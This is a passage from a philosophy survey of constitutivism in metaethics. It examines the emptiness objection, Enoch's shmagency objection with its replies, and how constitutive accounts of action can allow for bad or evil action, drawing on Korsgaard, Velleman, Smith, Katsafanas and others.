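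Kantians agree that Caligula has no reason to cause maximal suffering, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes quite different arguments for this. Korsgaard's argument implies that he is mistaken by his own standards, because anyone who values anything must value humanity, though poor reflection or ignorance may keep him from ever realising it. Street will reply that she has already stipulated that he reflects perfectly and is fully informed. According to the encyclopedia, Stephen Engstrom grants that we can conceive of a coherent Caligula without contradiction, but rules him out by appealing to general facts about moral sensibility, people's dependence on one another and their need to coordinate.

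Onora O'Neill also begins with people who depend on one another. Their powers are limited, and no instinct or shared law coordinates them in advance, so they can reason together only on principles that others could follow. She argues that such a group can't coherently adopt principles that would destroy or undermine its members' agency, which rules out principles of harm, coercion and deception. This result is substantive, but she assumes a good deal about the agents' situation to reach it. Caligula doesn't want everyone to adopt his principle, because he doesn't want to be tortured himself. He may also have little need to reason with anyone if he has enough soldiers.

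Street herself has looked for more content in recent work, suggesting that ethics could be objective if it were the best or only solution to a problem that every agent faces. Her candidate is the problem of attachment and loss, which arises because anyone who cares about something can lose it. Drawing on Buddhist thought, she proposes that people can escape this vulnerability by identifying with pure awareness rather than with their own point of view, and she connects that standpoint with compassion. If she is right, even Caligula's attachment to cruelty could give him a way into ethics. But the encyclopedia notes a tension between this impersonal standpoint and the first-person point of view people have to live from. Caligula might also cope with loss by becoming indifferent to it, which would not make him compassionate.

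### Thin and rich notions of action

Constitutivists could avoid the emptiness objection by putting more into their account of action, but then they'd have to defend the addition. Katsafanas's driving example shows the difficulty. A rich account of driving, which includes the aim of obeying traffic laws, would give every driver a reason to obey them. But the thin account, on which driving is just operating a vehicle, is correct, because a getaway driver with no interest in the speed limit is still driving.

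Theories of action face the same choice. Almost everyone would accept that action is movement directed at a goal. Katsafanas says it would be astonishing if someone could derive from this alone that people have reason to help one another. Deriving it from the claim that action is movement governed by the categorical imperative would be much less interesting, because the dispute would then be about that claim. A rich account may still be true, but its defender has to show that people who seem to act without the extra element are not really acting.

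Katsafanas thinks this dilemma tempts constitutivists to equivocate. They use a thin notion of some feature to argue that it is built into action, then a rich notion of it to derive norms. He makes this charge in most detail against Velleman. Suppose Velleman is right that the coffee drinker wants to know what she is doing. He also says that she has more reason to do whatever would give her a *better* understanding of herself, which requires her to want as much understanding as she can get. The coffee example gives no evidence of that stronger desire. Someone who wants to know about the Second World War can be content with a popular history, and the coffee drinker might likewise be content with a rough idea of herself.

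The gap matters because Velleman can criticise the torturer who knows that he is cruel only by appealing to the stronger desire. A gentler life might make more sense as a whole, but the torturer may not care about making more sense than he already does.

According to Katsafanas, Korsgaard's theory has an analogous problem. Any action requires partial unity, which the Mafioso already has plenty of, but she moves from this to the complete unity that makes an action good.

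Katsafanas doesn't entirely escape the dilemma either, since most of the content of his account comes from his theory of human drives. He adds this theory openly, so he isn't equivocating. But it assumes much more than goal-directed movement, and many people who accept that they act will reject it.

### Smith's argument from the ideal agent

Michael Smith has made the boldest attempt to derive a moral conclusion from a thin account of agency. He starts with what he calls the standard story, on which a movement is an action if a belief and a desire cause it in the right way. This story usually appeals to followers of Hume, who think we can't rationally criticise what people want for its own sake. If Maya walks to Central Square to buy ice cream but the shop there has closed, we can criticise her desire to go there because it rests on a false belief. Her desire for ice cream doesn't rest on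 a belief in this way. Smith thinks the standard story nevertheless supplies a standard for final desires like this one.

Davis (2016), in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, sets out Smith's reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The concept of an agent brings with it a standard for good agents, just as the concept of a toaster does for toasters. Good agents are good at knowing the world and at realising their final desires in it.
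2. An ideal agent exercises both capacities fully, and would do so across a wide range of circumstances.
3. These capacities can conflict. If an agent wants for its own sake to believe something, it can reliably satisfy that desire only by believing the thing even when the evidence is against it.
4. The agent would be more coherent if it had a stronger desire not to interfere with its own capacity to form beliefs. So an ideal agent has that desire.
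5. The same conflict could arise tomorrow. So an ideal agent also wants not to interfere with its future reasoning, and wants to make sure that it will still be able to reason.
6. It would be arbitrary to want this for oneself and not for other rational agents. So an ideal agent wants it for them too.
7. What an agent has reason to do depends on what its ideal counterpart would want. So every agent has reason not to interfere with the exercise of anyone's rational capacities, and to help others to have such capacities.

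Smith conjectures that these are our basic moral obligations. If Smith is right, Street's Caligula has a reason to leave his victims alone because an ideal version of him would want to, even though nothing he values supports it.

An agent who never wanted to believe anything in defiance of the evidence wouldn't seem to need the desire that Smith adds in step 4. Smith can say that an ideal agent must be prepared in case it ever wants to believe such a thing. But a critic can still ask why coherence should decide the matter. Smith considers an alternative ideal, the agent with the best combined score for knowledge and desire satisfaction, however divided its mind, and finds it unappealing. He may be right, but the standard story doesn't mention coherence, and a desire and a belief can produce an action even in a thoroughly divided mind. More generally, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia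 of Philosophy, critics often accuse theories based on ideal rationality of circularity, because these theories offer no independent reason to accept the ideal.

The move to other people in step 6 has drawn the most opposition. Smith supports it by pointing out that an agent can't reliably exercise its capacities unless others leave it alone and sometimes help. They are in the same position, so he thinks it would be arbitrary not to extend the same concern to them. Davis credits a referee with the worry that this covers only people near enough to affect the agent. Davis replies that any rational agent might in principle come to affect one's capacities, and that treating like cases alike requires concern for all of them.

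This doesn't answer an egoist. If Maya depends on other people's restraint, she has a reason to want *them* to be restrained. She could secure that by threats, or by hiding her intentions, without being restrained herself. Her distinction between herself and others isn't obviously arbitrary either, since the capacities she uses to get what she wants are her own.

Smith also argues that the reasons for keeping one's rational capacities in working order would survive a change of personal identity. Suppose Maya begins a long calculation and changes so much that a different person finishes it. If she should still want the reasoning to go well, then her concern doesn't depend on the reasoner being her. That seems plausible when the other person is continuing Maya's calculation, but Smith needs the concern to extend even to a stranger in another city who isn't continuing anything of hers.

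Step 7 faces Silverstein's cotton knife objection, that a standard for a kind of thing does not by itself give anyone a reason. Smith lists burglars, along with toasters, as a kind with such a standard. An ideal burglar would want to learn about alarm systems, but an actual burglar has no reason to learn about them unless he has some reason to burgle. Smith can answer that nobody has to be a burglar, whereas everyone who asks about reasons is an agent. This answer relies on the claim that agency is inescapable, and Smith would also have to explain why an inescapable standard should give reasons.

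If the whole argument does work, the requirements to help and not to interfere would clearly be substantive, but they can conflict. Davis considers someone who wants to take a drug that may impair her reasoning. Stopping her would interfere with her exercise of her capacities now, but leaving her alone would fail to protect them for later. He also strongly wishes not to spend his own summers studying econometrics, though he is told that it would greatly improve his knowledge of the world. Davis argues that an ideal agent's obligations should not conflict in this way, because an agent who intended to meet conflicting obligations couldn't carry out all its intentions. He concludes that there should at least be a presumption against interfering, and defends the stronger view that non-interference is always required and help only sometimes.

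Davis points out that both requirements concern rational capacities and not well-being. They would therefore not directly rule out hurting a creature that can feel pain but is too simple to have those capacities. Smith had earlier suggested, tentatively, that rationality requires people to want as much happiness as possible, which would cover that creature. But Katsafanas reports that Smith reached this suggestion by a different method, starting from considered judgments about what reason requires people to want in particular cases and looking for general desires that fit them. Someone who starts with humane judgments will probably end up with humane desires, but Caligula would not start with humane judgments.

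### An end that action might exclude

To refute the emptiness objection, a constitutivist would need to start from an account of action about as thin as goal-directed movement and prove that anything that acts in this sense is subject to a standard that excludes at least one contested end. Excluding the end of drawing a round square wouldn't be enough, because nobody defends that end. Nor would it be enough to exclude cruelty by adding the premise that agents depend on one another, because the norm would then apply only to agents who depend on others.

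A substantive end can be less dramatic than Caligula's. Smith's argument may come closest to establishing one in its fourth step, before it reaches other people. Imagine a mother whose son went missing years ago, and who wants above all to go on believing that he is alive, whatever the evidence. Some people would say that she has every reason to protect this belief, and others that she is wronging herself. If Smith is right, an ideal version of her would care more about following the evidence. Smith would then have drawn a substantive conclusion about what to want from an account of action that contains no moral ideas. But the mother can plan her days, lay a place for her son at dinner and write letters to the police without caring about this ideal. Smith would have to show that doing these things already commits her to it.

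## Whether an agent can opt out of agency

If Korsgaard could prove that Maya can't be an agent unless she keeps her promise to Ruth, Maya might accept the proof and say that she doesn't mind not being an agent. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) bases an objection to every kind of constitutivism on a reply like this. He imagines a shmagent, which is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists think all agents have. Its "shmactions" resemble actions but also lack that aim. In a speech that Ferrero (2009) quotes in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, the shmagent lets Korsgaard classify its movements however she likes, since "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent".

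The objection allows that Korsgaard or Velleman may be right about what action is, and even that norms follow from the nature of action. But they would still have to explain why anyone should care about being an agent.

### Chess and shmess

Two people might move chess pieces around a board to make attractive patterns. If a passing chess player tells them they should have moved the rook, they can say that they are playing another game, which we could call shmess. They would need a reason to play chess before its aim had any bearing on what they should do.

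Even people who are already playing chess can ask for such a reason. In *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Paakkunainen (2018) imagines someone who invents a game of stealing food from children and then can't stop playing. The rules determine which thefts are good moves, but they don't seem to give him any reason to steal.

Enoch thinks that agency is like these games. If he is right, the nature of agency yields only conditional claims, such as "if Maya has a reason to be an agent, she has a reason to keep her promise". A constitutivist could look elsewhere for a reason to be an agent, but would then have to admit that some reasons don't come from the nature of agency. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, states the argument like this:

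1. If constitutivism is true, we can't escape the features of agency that explain our reasons.
2. We can escape them.
3. So constitutivism is false.

Constitutivists can't avoid the problem by appealing to some wider activity that includes both agency and shmagency. Ferrero points out that a critic could then imagine a being indifferent to the wider activity, and so on without end.

### Asking is already acting

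Ferrero rejects the second premise because he thinks agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, since anyone who does something on purpose is exercising agency. Maya exercises it when she plays chess, and also when she puts the board away and wonders what to do next. Second, agency is closed under its own operation. Maya can stop playing chess while she considers whether to play, but she can't stop being an agent while she considers whether to be one, because weighing reasons for action is an exercise of agency.

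Ferrero accepts that people can stop being agents. They do it whenever they fall asleep, and can do it deliberately. But a patient deciding whether to have a general anaesthetic is looking for a good enough reason to have it. If she decides in favour, she still has to sign the form and turn up at the hospital. So she remains an agent until the anaesthetic takes effect.

If the shmagent is really arguing with Korsgaard, it is giving reasons and asking for them, so it is an agent. If it is completely indifferent to the standards of agency, its speech is no more of a challenge than the same words from a parrot.

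Enoch suggests that someone who can't leave the game of agency might still play it half-heartedly and under protest. This seems possible in chess, where a woman playing at gunpoint could make all the right moves without caring whether she won. Ferrero answers that she is only pretending to play, and that pretending is something she does on purpose. This means she can't pretend to be an agent without being one. She might find agency tiring and resent its demands, but they could still apply to her.

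Velleman argues that the shmagent's question, "Why be an agent?", is incomplete. Someone who asks "How does one win?" must name a game before anyone can answer, because the game determines what would count as an answer. If the shmagent is asking whether to *choose* agency, Velleman thinks only the aim of agency can settle what to choose. If it is asking whether to "shmoose" agency, we don't know what the question means. He also thinks that agents will get a favourable answer, because having the aim of self-understanding helps people to understand themselves.

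Paakkunainen objects that this assumes what Velleman has to prove. Suppose Maya has bet her home on a game of chess. The rules and aim of chess settle how to win, but her home gives her a reason to try to win that doesn't come from chess. Velleman needs to show that nothing outside the aim of agency could bear on a choice the way Maya's home bears on her game.

### From "can't avoid" to "should"

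In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) grants that people can't avoid agency but denies that this helps constitutivism. He says, in a passage Leffler quotes, that inferring "you should do this" from "you inescapably do this" is "not even the tiniest little bit" better than inferring it from "you actually do this". In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) gives the example of someone falling from a great height. Because she can't stop falling, it makes little sense to ask whether she should be falling.

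Katsafanas can reply that falling isn't an aim. Nothing counts as falling successfully, so the woman's inability to stop gives her no standard to meet. Aims set standards, and by his premise Success they also give reasons. Inescapability only ensures that every agent has those reasons.

This answers the complaint about inferring "should" from "can't avoid", but it depends entirely on Success. That premise implies that the man who can't stop stealing food from children has some reason to steal. Katsafanas can accept this, as he does for the terrorist, and say that far better reasons outweigh it. Paakkunainen thinks most constitutivists would find this too hard to accept. If every aim gives reasons, the aim of agency is just one source of reasons among many, although it is the one everyone shares.

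The complaint applies less to Ferrero's argument. As Leffler explains, Ferrero uses inescapability only to show that nobody can stand outside agency and demand a reason to enter it. Constitutivists still have to explain where the norms of agency get their authority.

Another of Enoch's arguments is harder to answer. A philosopher might write a paper arguing that nobody should write philosophy papers, because writing them corrupts the mind. She would be acting against her own conclusion, but if her argument were sound, other philosophers should still stop writing papers. Similarly, perhaps nobody can ask for a reason to be an agent without already being one, but that doesn't give them a reason to be one. Ferrero concedes something close to this when he says that constitutivism disarms the sceptic who asks for such a reason instead of refuting him. He can add that agents are free to ask themselves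 whether they have a reason to be agents, and that Enoch hasn't shown that they would fail to find an answer.

### Doing without a reason to be an agent

Silverstein thinks constitutivists should stop calling agency inescapable. While he is in his office, anything he does to leave it, such as standing up, happens there, but it doesn't follow that he is trapped. Similarly, people can leave agency by acting one last time.

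Silverstein's own defence depends on who is asking whether to be an agent. Agents often ask versions of this question, for example when they wonder whether to take a nap or have a third martini. He says the constitutive norm of action settles the answer, and that the answer may be to give up agency for a while. Suppose every action aimed at the agent's own pleasure. People who think too much about pleasure often fail to get it, so this aim might give them a reason to stop deliberating. The aim would keep its authority, since it would give them their reason for leaving agency.

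If a non-agent is asking, Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense. Nobody wakes up for a reason, because a sleeper can't yet do anything for a reason. Enoch could reply that a shmagent has reasons for shmaction instead, but we could also say that rocks perform "ractions", and this wouldn't show that rocks have reasons for them. Silverstein claims that a reason for action just is a consideration suitably related to action's constitutive aim. If he is right, agents don't need a further reason to care about the aim. His defence therefore depends on the case for this identification, which he later offered as an alternative to Success.

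Paakkunainen doubts that the shmagent's question is meaningless. A being that never acted might still think about philosophy and wonder whether agents have any reason to be agents. But she argues that constitutivism doesn't need an answer. We can explain why a ball is red by describing how its surface reflects light and how people see it, without finding some further red thing that makes it red. Constitutivists likewise hope to explain reasons by the standards of agency, and they don't need a further reason to be an agent. If such a reason existed and came from agency, they would have to explain it the same way as all the others. If it came from somewhere else, it wouldn't help them show how agency gives rise to reasons.

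This seems a good answer to the demand for a reason to be an agent. But constitutivists still have to explain why the standards of agency give people reasons when the standards of chess don't. Paakkunainen agrees, and says they already had to explain this before Enoch raised his objection.

She sketches one way of doing it. Normative reasons are the considerations that a person takes into account when deliberating well, and a constitutivist can try to show that deliberating well is the same as deliberating well *as an agent*. This isn't true of every role, as the burglar example showed. To show that agency is different, a constitutivist would need an account of it that is independently plausible and matches our firmest judgments about what people have reason to do. An account with too little content to give Allen a reason to spare his uncle would fail this test, and constitutivists can't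 repair it by adding whatever norms they want.

### Martians who never joined

Leffler accepts that someone who is already an agent can't step outside agency to question it, but he points out that a shmagent might never have been an agent. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that Korsgaard is right about agency, and then describes a race of intelligent, well-informed Martians whose behaviour comes from ordinary beliefs and desires. They don't form maxims or ask whether these could be universal laws, so the categorical imperative plays no part in their psychology. By Korsgaard's standards, they are not agents.

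Yet the Martians behave much as people do. Suppose a Martian violinist is offered a solo on the day of a friend's wedding. It considers the fee, how much it would enjoy the concert, and how upset its friend would be. It decides that its friend's feelings matter most, turns down the offer, and can explain why. These considerations seem to be reasons. They count for or against playing, some weigh more than others, and together they settle what the Martian does. Leffler says that anyone who prefers to call them "shmeasons" may do so, since they play the same role as reasons.

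Some AI systems might also fit this description, since it doesn't depend on where the beings come from. The Martians don't need to have beliefs and desires to fit it either. Leffler describes Saturnians who are moved by "besires", single mental states that both represent the world and push them to behave in certain ways. To test Velleman's theory, we could imagine similar beings who weigh reasons without any drive to understand themselves.

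The Martian can sensibly ask whether it should become an agent in Korsgaard's sense, since it would then be subject to new norms. Leffler concludes that someone outside agency can ask for a reason to become an agent. He also thinks that Martians and humans have the same kind of reasons, so a theory that explains only human reasons is probably wrong about human reasons too.

A constitutivist could answer that humans can't turn into Martians. That is irrelevant if human and Martian reasons need the same explanation, but they may not. Leffler mentions Douglas Lavin's view that different kinds of agents are subject to different norms because they are constituted differently. Korsgaard says that instincts do for other animals what principles do for people. Leffler thinks this may be plausible for animals, but not for beings that deliberate as we do.

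The constitutivist could instead deny that the Martians have reasons. According to Silverstein, critics who think that beliefs and desires are enough for acting on a reason disagree with Korsgaard's account of action, which Enoch had promised not to dispute. The same complaint applies to Leffler, who grants Korsgaard's theory of agency and then describes beings that make the theory hard to believe. But this reply doesn't help Korsgaard much, because she would have to say that the Martian has no reason to turn down the solo, even though it thought about its friend's feelings and declined because of them.

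She might do better to argue that the Martians are agents after all. A Martian that gives similar facts similar weight on different occasions could be following a principle, whether or not it thinks of itself as doing so. Leffler says showing this would take a lot of argument. Even if the argument worked, it would establish only the weak version of the categorical imperative, which a Martian careerist could also satisfy.

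Smith's theory avoids the problem in another way, by basing a person's reasons on what an ideal version of her would want. She can have these reasons even if she is far from ideal herself, so perhaps the Martians could have them too. Leffler asks why anyone should listen to an ideal adviser rather than a "shmideal" one, who is slightly less than perfect. He imagines an adviser who prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. These preferences are incoherent, but she likes spaghetti bolognese more than any of them, so the incoherence never affects what she would cook. Smith can say that people find out what they have reason to do by deliberating well, which is what ideal agents do best. Leffler replies that deliberating well enough may be sufficient.

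### Agency in the sense nobody can question from outside

Ferrero distinguishes the general concept of agency from particular conceptions of it. The concept covers anyone who can act in light of what she takes to be reasons, and can ask for and give reasons. Korsgaard's theory of self-constitution and Velleman's theory of self-understanding are rival conceptions of what this ability involves. Ferrero suggests that a shmagent who is indifferent to self-constitution, but otherwise acts much as people do, is rejecting Korsgaard's conception. If so, the shmagent is an agent with a different view of agency.

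His argument for inescapability concerns only the general concept of agency. Someone who asks whether she has reason to be an agent is already looking for reasons, and if she is serious, she is prepared to act on what she finds. It doesn't follow that she is trying to unify herself or make sense of her life. The Martians are agents in this general sense, so they, like Maya, can't question agency from outside it.

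This notion of agency requires an agent to let reasons make a difference to what she does and, once she has decided on something, to take the necessary means, as the patient does when she turns up for her anaesthetic. This is roughly the instrumental principle. Of the more ambitious aims, Katsafanas's stable approval probably comes closest to following from this notion, since he derives that aim from deliberation itself, but it too gives little guidance. Ferrero himself allows that the general concept of agency may be too thin to support substantive norms, and that constitutivists may have to derive them from richer conceptions.

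Leffler reports an objection from Evan Tiffany, who agrees that nobody can opt out of agency in some minimal sense but thinks people can opt out of the richer kind that constitutivists use to derive norms. Leffler says this begs the question, since constitutivists think the richer kind is the only relevant one. They may be right, but they need a separate argument that anyone who weighs reasons must also have the aim they propose. The fact that anyone who asks for reasons is an agent doesn't establish this.

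Without such an argument, the inescapable part of agency requires very little of Allen. He can consider whether to murder his uncle, weigh the inheritance against the risk of prison, and buy the poison. He is an agent throughout, and nothing agency requires of him gives him a reason to abandon the plan.

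## How bad action is possible

Nothing in the inescapable part of agency counts against Allen's plan to murder his uncle. Constitutivists who adopt a richer account of action have the opposite problem. If every action meets some standard and the murder doesn't, then the murder isn't an action, so Allen hasn't acted wrongly.

Katsafanas states the problem in general terms, and credits it to Peter Railton, who raised it in 1997, and Phil Clark, who raised it in 2001. Constitutivists want to move from the first of these claims to the second:

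- (i) Action has the constitutive feature F.
- (ii) F is the standard of success for action.

By (i), every action has F. By (ii), whatever has F is a success. So every action is a success, and nobody can act badly.

### Trying and failing

The usual reply is that aiming at F makes something an action, while achieving F makes it a good one. This works only if people can aim at F without achieving it. Velleman's first candidate, autonomy, failed this test, but self-understanding passes. A man who storms out of a meeting may think he is defending a colleague when he is jealous of her. He is trying to make sense of what he is doing, but he gets it wrong. Katsafanas's aims also pass, since the anxious Maya who leaves the party seeks an approval that would last, but her approval wouldn't last.

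The reply shows that an action can be bad by a theory's own standard, but not that the actions most people call bad fall short of that standard. A chess player who blunders is trying to win, but Allen isn't trying to be decent. He may understand himself perfectly and stand by the murder.

Korsgaard can't use the reply so easily, because her theory relies on a principle instead of an aim. Bachman (2018), in *Shared Agency in the Kingdom of Ends*, explains that someone who fails to comply with a constitutive principle is not engaging in the activity at all. In baseball, a pitcher has to start with a foot on the rubber, a slab set into the mound. If he throws from somewhere else, his throw doesn't count as a pitch, even a bad one. In Katsafanas's reconstruction of Korsgaard's argument, one step is that something is an action if and only if its principle is the categorical imperative. If so,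 anyone who followed another principle would not be acting.

Korsgaard thinks that agents are subject to the categorical imperative because they give themselves this law by acting, so she has to explain how someone who acts against it has given it to himself. She could say that the principle governs even actions that violate it, as a speed limit applies to a speeding driver. But a government imposes the speed limit, so the comparison doesn't explain how an agent gives himself a law that he is breaking. An aim-based theory can point to something the agent is trying to do as the source of its standard.

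### Shabby houses and divided souls

Korsgaard answers that actions meet their standard to different degrees. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard’s Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains this with Korsgaard's example of a house. A house is for shelter, so its builder has to arrange walls and a roof to keep out the weather. A house with a leaky roof is a bad house because it shelters poorly. Something with no walls and no roof isn't a house.

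Korsgaard holds that the function of action is to unify its agent. As Katsafanas quotes her, "an action can unify and constitute its agent to a greater or lesser degree". A good action comes from a choice that makes the person into a well-ordered whole, while a bad action unifies the person poorly, but well enough to count as an action. She can therefore say that Allen acts, though defectively, when he poisons his uncle.

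According to Pauer-Studer, Korsgaard describes two kinds of poorly unified agent. One voluntarily takes somebody else's will as his law, like a clerk who does whatever his employer tells him. The other makes his own law but chooses the wrong one. To explain the second kind, she draws on Plato's *Republic*, which compares people's souls to cities with different constitutions. In the just soul, reason rules for the good of the whole. Plato then describes four other constitutions, each worse than the one before, and Korsgaard assigns a principle to each. Maya's promise to play at Ruth's wedding shows how they differ.

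- **Timocracy (honour).** Maya does what will earn her respect. She keeps her promise if people would despise her for breaking it, but if her fellow musicians would think her a fool for turning down the solo, her principle tells her to break it.
- **Oligarchy (prudence).** Maya keeps her promise because unreliable musicians get less work. Her other desires remain as strong as ever, and she holds them down by thinking about what they would cost her. Plato says that such a person is in a way two people.
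- **Democracy (wantonness).** Maya does whatever she feels like doing. Plato's democratic man drinks to flute music one day and takes only water the next, and he dabbles in exercise, politics and philosophy. Maya might accept both invitations and practise for neither.
- **Tyranny (obsession).** Maya wants to be a famous soloist, and this desire rules everything else in her. She would break any promise and give up any friend for it.

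The first three Mayas fit Korsgaard's theory well. Each has a general principle, so each can act, but her principle unifies her only in favorable circumstances. The democratic Maya will get things done as long as her desires happen to agree, but she will defeat her own plans when they conflict.

The tyrant is different, because an obsession can organise a whole life. The tyrannical Maya practises every day and never wavers. She seems far more unified than the democratic Maya and nearly as unified as the just person. If bad action is a failure of unity, she should rank near the top, but Plato ranks her last.

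Korsgaard can answer that one part of the tyrant has conquered the rest. A dictatorship is unified too, but its decisions are the dictator's, and it would be misleading to call them the country's. In Korsgaard's view, an action has to come from the person as a whole rather than from a force at work in her, and an obsession seems to be such a force. This is true of some people. A gambler who sells his children's belongings to keep playing may well feel that something has taken him over.

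### Is an evil person badly put together?

Korsgaard's description of a bad agent as someone taken over by a desire fits some wrongdoers but not others. Fred, the serial killer who likes a challenge, doesn't feel that anything has taken him over. He could consider his desire to kill, compare it with his other desires, and decide that killing is what he most wants to do with his life. Pauer-Studer argues more generally that people often reflect carefully on how to carry out evil plans, and may then operate as a whole in just the way Korsgaard requires. To say that Fred's desire is only a force within him, Korsgaard would need a test that his desire fails and a good person's love of justice passes. The test can't be whether the desire is evil, because she is trying to explain what is bad about his actions by their failure to unify him.

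Korsgaard's description of bad action also has an awkward consequence for blame. She says that bad actions fail to unify their agents as authors of what they do, so the worse an action is, the less it is the agent's own. But people blame a criminal more when they learn that he planned his crimes for years and stands by them, and less when they learn that he acted from a compulsion.

Rose-Barry (2017), in *Defective Actions and Tyrannical Souls*, concludes that Korsgaard can't adequately account for evil actions or evil people. He thinks anyone who sees self-constitution as the key to agency has to abandon the Platonic and Kantian elements of her theory. The rest of the theory might still be true, since people do make themselves who they are through their choices. But Fred has done that as thoroughly as anybody, so self-constitution alone wouldn't count against him.

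Pauer-Studer finds another problem in the idea of choosing the wrong law: it seems to conflict with Korsgaard's justification of morality. Korsgaard argues there that a free will has to give itself a law, and that this law is the categorical imperative. If that is true, it seems impossible for a free will to give itself some other law, such as honour, as she says it can when she explains bad action.

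Korsgaard can reply that the categorical imperative, unlike the moral law, requires only a law of some sort, and that honour can serve as that law. But then the timocratic Maya complies with the categorical imperative when she breaks her promise to protect her reputation. She does violate the moral law, but Korsgaard concedes in *The Sources of Normativity* that her argument about free will doesn't establish the moral law. So Korsgaard can explain how Maya can choose honour, but she needs her further argument about public reasons to explain what is wrong with choosing it.

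### Rules that make a practice and rules that guide it

Pauer-Studer thinks a constitutive account can allow for bad action if it distinguishes two kinds of rules. Constitutive rules make up a practice, and someone who rejects them is no longer taking part. Regulative rules govern what participants do, and someone can break them and remain a participant. The same rule can be both constitutive and regulative. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways by mistake, her opponent corrects her and they carry on. If she keeps doing it, he will eventually conclude that she is no longer playing chess.

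Pauer-Studer applies this distinction to Kant's categorical imperative. On one formulation, people must act as members of a "realm of ends", a community of rational beings who live under common laws. She takes this to be the constitutive principle of morality. Other formulations are tests for particular maxims, such as whether everyone could act on a maxim, or whether acting on it would treat somebody merely as a means. These guide people who already take part in morality.

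On Pauer-Studer's view, a person can act badly in two ways. A man who exaggerates his travel expenses may know that his maxim fails the tests and do it anyway. He breaks a regulative rule, but he is still a moral agent, and he may feel guilty. Cohen's Mafioso rejects the tests altogether. He may lose his identity as a *moral* agent, but he is still an agent, because on this view the categorical imperative constitutes the practice of morality and not agency as such.

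This describes wrongdoing much better than Korsgaard's scale of unity does. People can fiddle their expenses without disturbing the unity of their souls, and an evil person can be as much an agent as a saint. But Pauer-Studer gives up Korsgaard's most ambitious claim, that everyone who acts is already committed to morality. She says that philosophers can't show this and shouldn't try. Instead, she offers people a reason to commit themselves. She argues that anyone who can be affected by other people's actions has reason to accept principles that require others to respect her, because she would otherwise be at the mercy of their arbitrary wills. Pauer-Studer insists that this reason is more than instrumental, but Street's Caligula, with enough soldiers, has little to fear from other people's wills and may not see how the reason could be anything more than instrumental.

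Korsgaard might try to apply the distinction to agency itself, saying that an agent may violate the categorical imperative in a particular action but can't reject it altogether. She already makes a similar claim about logic, that someone who rejected a basic rule of inference outright could hardly be said to think, though people who reason badly on one occasion still have minds. *Agency's Constitutive Normativity* (Berdini 2019) supports part of this with its discussion of "disorders of agency", in which a person's individual actions lack the consistency, self-reflection and unity that Korsgaard requires, although her agency neither fades nor breaks down. The proposal would therefore account for lapses, but not for Fred, who rejects the moral law in everything he does.

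### Does a norm bind only those who can break it?

Korsgaard can't avoid the problem by accepting that nobody ever acts against the categorical imperative, because she also holds that "there is no normativity if you cannot go wrong". A falling apple can't disobey the law of gravity, so the law isn't a norm for apples. In *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, Lavin (2004) asks what has to be possible for a principle to bind someone.

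In *The Error Condition*, Fix explains Lavin's distinction between two main readings of the idea that a principle can bind an agent only if error is possible. On the *imperatival* reading, the agent must be able to violate the principle. On the *logical* reading, there only has to be some kind of action that would violate it, whether or not this agent could perform it. For example, on the logical reading, the principle against lying still binds a woman so honest that she could never bring herself to lie, because a lie would violate it. On the imperatival reading, it doesn't bind her, so becoming perfect at following the norm has freed her from it.

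Lavin rejects the imperatival reading, partly because he thinks constitutivists can't accept it. They say the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow certain principles. If agents must also be able to violate these principles, then the capacity to act is equally a capacity to violate them, and nothing in the nature of agency favours following over violating.

Fix agrees that following and violating can't be two abilities on a par, but he thinks the logical reading makes the same mistake, since it still treats violation as something a possible agent can do. He distinguishes what a person can *do* with a capacity from what can *happen* when she uses it. Someone who can walk can also trip, unlike a rock or a goldfish. Tripping is a way for walking to go wrong, not a second skill, and we understand it only because we know what walking is. Gilbert Ryle made the same point when he called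 spelling a competence and misspelling a liability. In Fix's view, a principle binds a person only if error can happen in her own actions.

Such errors needn't come from ignorance. Fix borrows J. L. Austin's example of a soldier who hears the order to turn right and turns left, although he is paying attention and knows his right from his left. A perfect agent wouldn't make this mistake, but Fix thinks even she can fail, because the world is partly outside her control. She might be building a sandcastle flawlessly, well above the tideline, when a wave from an undersea volcano destroys it.

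This is a good answer to Lavin's argument, since nobody supposes that being able to walk commits a person equally to walking and falling over. But falling over is accidental, and Allen murders his uncle on purpose. Fix says in a note that intentional violation is an important question that he leaves aside. Another of his notes suggests how he might approach it. A doctor may kill a patient because her skill is incomplete or because she uses it maliciously, and Fix describes the second doctor's capacity as perverted. Perhaps Allen's capacity to act is perverted too, but we can say this of the doctor because we know that medicine is for healing. Fix's example of a principle that belongs to the capacity to act is that agents should take sufficient means to their ends, and Allen satisfies that principle if he chooses a poison that will kill his uncle.

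### Why aim for more than a little?

Korsgaard's appeal to degrees creates a new problem, which Katsafanas calls the maximization problem. It runs as follows:

1. To leave room for bad action, the constitutive feature must come in degrees.
2. Acting commits an agent to having that feature to some degree.
3. A good action has the feature completely, or to a high degree.
4. So the commitment that comes with acting is not yet a commitment to acting well.

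This problem is hard to see in chess because checkmate is all or nothing. A player who wins clumsily has still won, and nobody has to explain why she should have wanted to win more fully. The problem also doesn't arise for the instrumental principle, because for any given end an agent either takes the necessary means or doesn't.

Velleman can't avoid this problem, because he ranks reasons by how well they let an agent understand herself, and the coffee drinker may be content with a rough idea. Katsafanas adds that she might regret having the aim, because she would rather not know some things about herself. Velleman could say that whenever she compares two options, her aim favours the one that makes more sense. But if both make enough sense to satisfy her, the aim gives her no reason to care about the difference. Most wrongdoers understand their actions well enough to satisfy themselves.

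The problem affects Katsafanas's two aims differently. An agent's approval of an action either would survive further knowledge of her motives or wouldn't, so he doesn't have to explain why she should seek more than approval that would survive. But resistance comes in degrees, and approving of it doesn't commit anyone to seeking as much as possible, as Silk's example of making money showed. Without a better argument, Katsafanas's theory gives people a reason to overcome only some resistance, and doing a crossword every morning may be enough.

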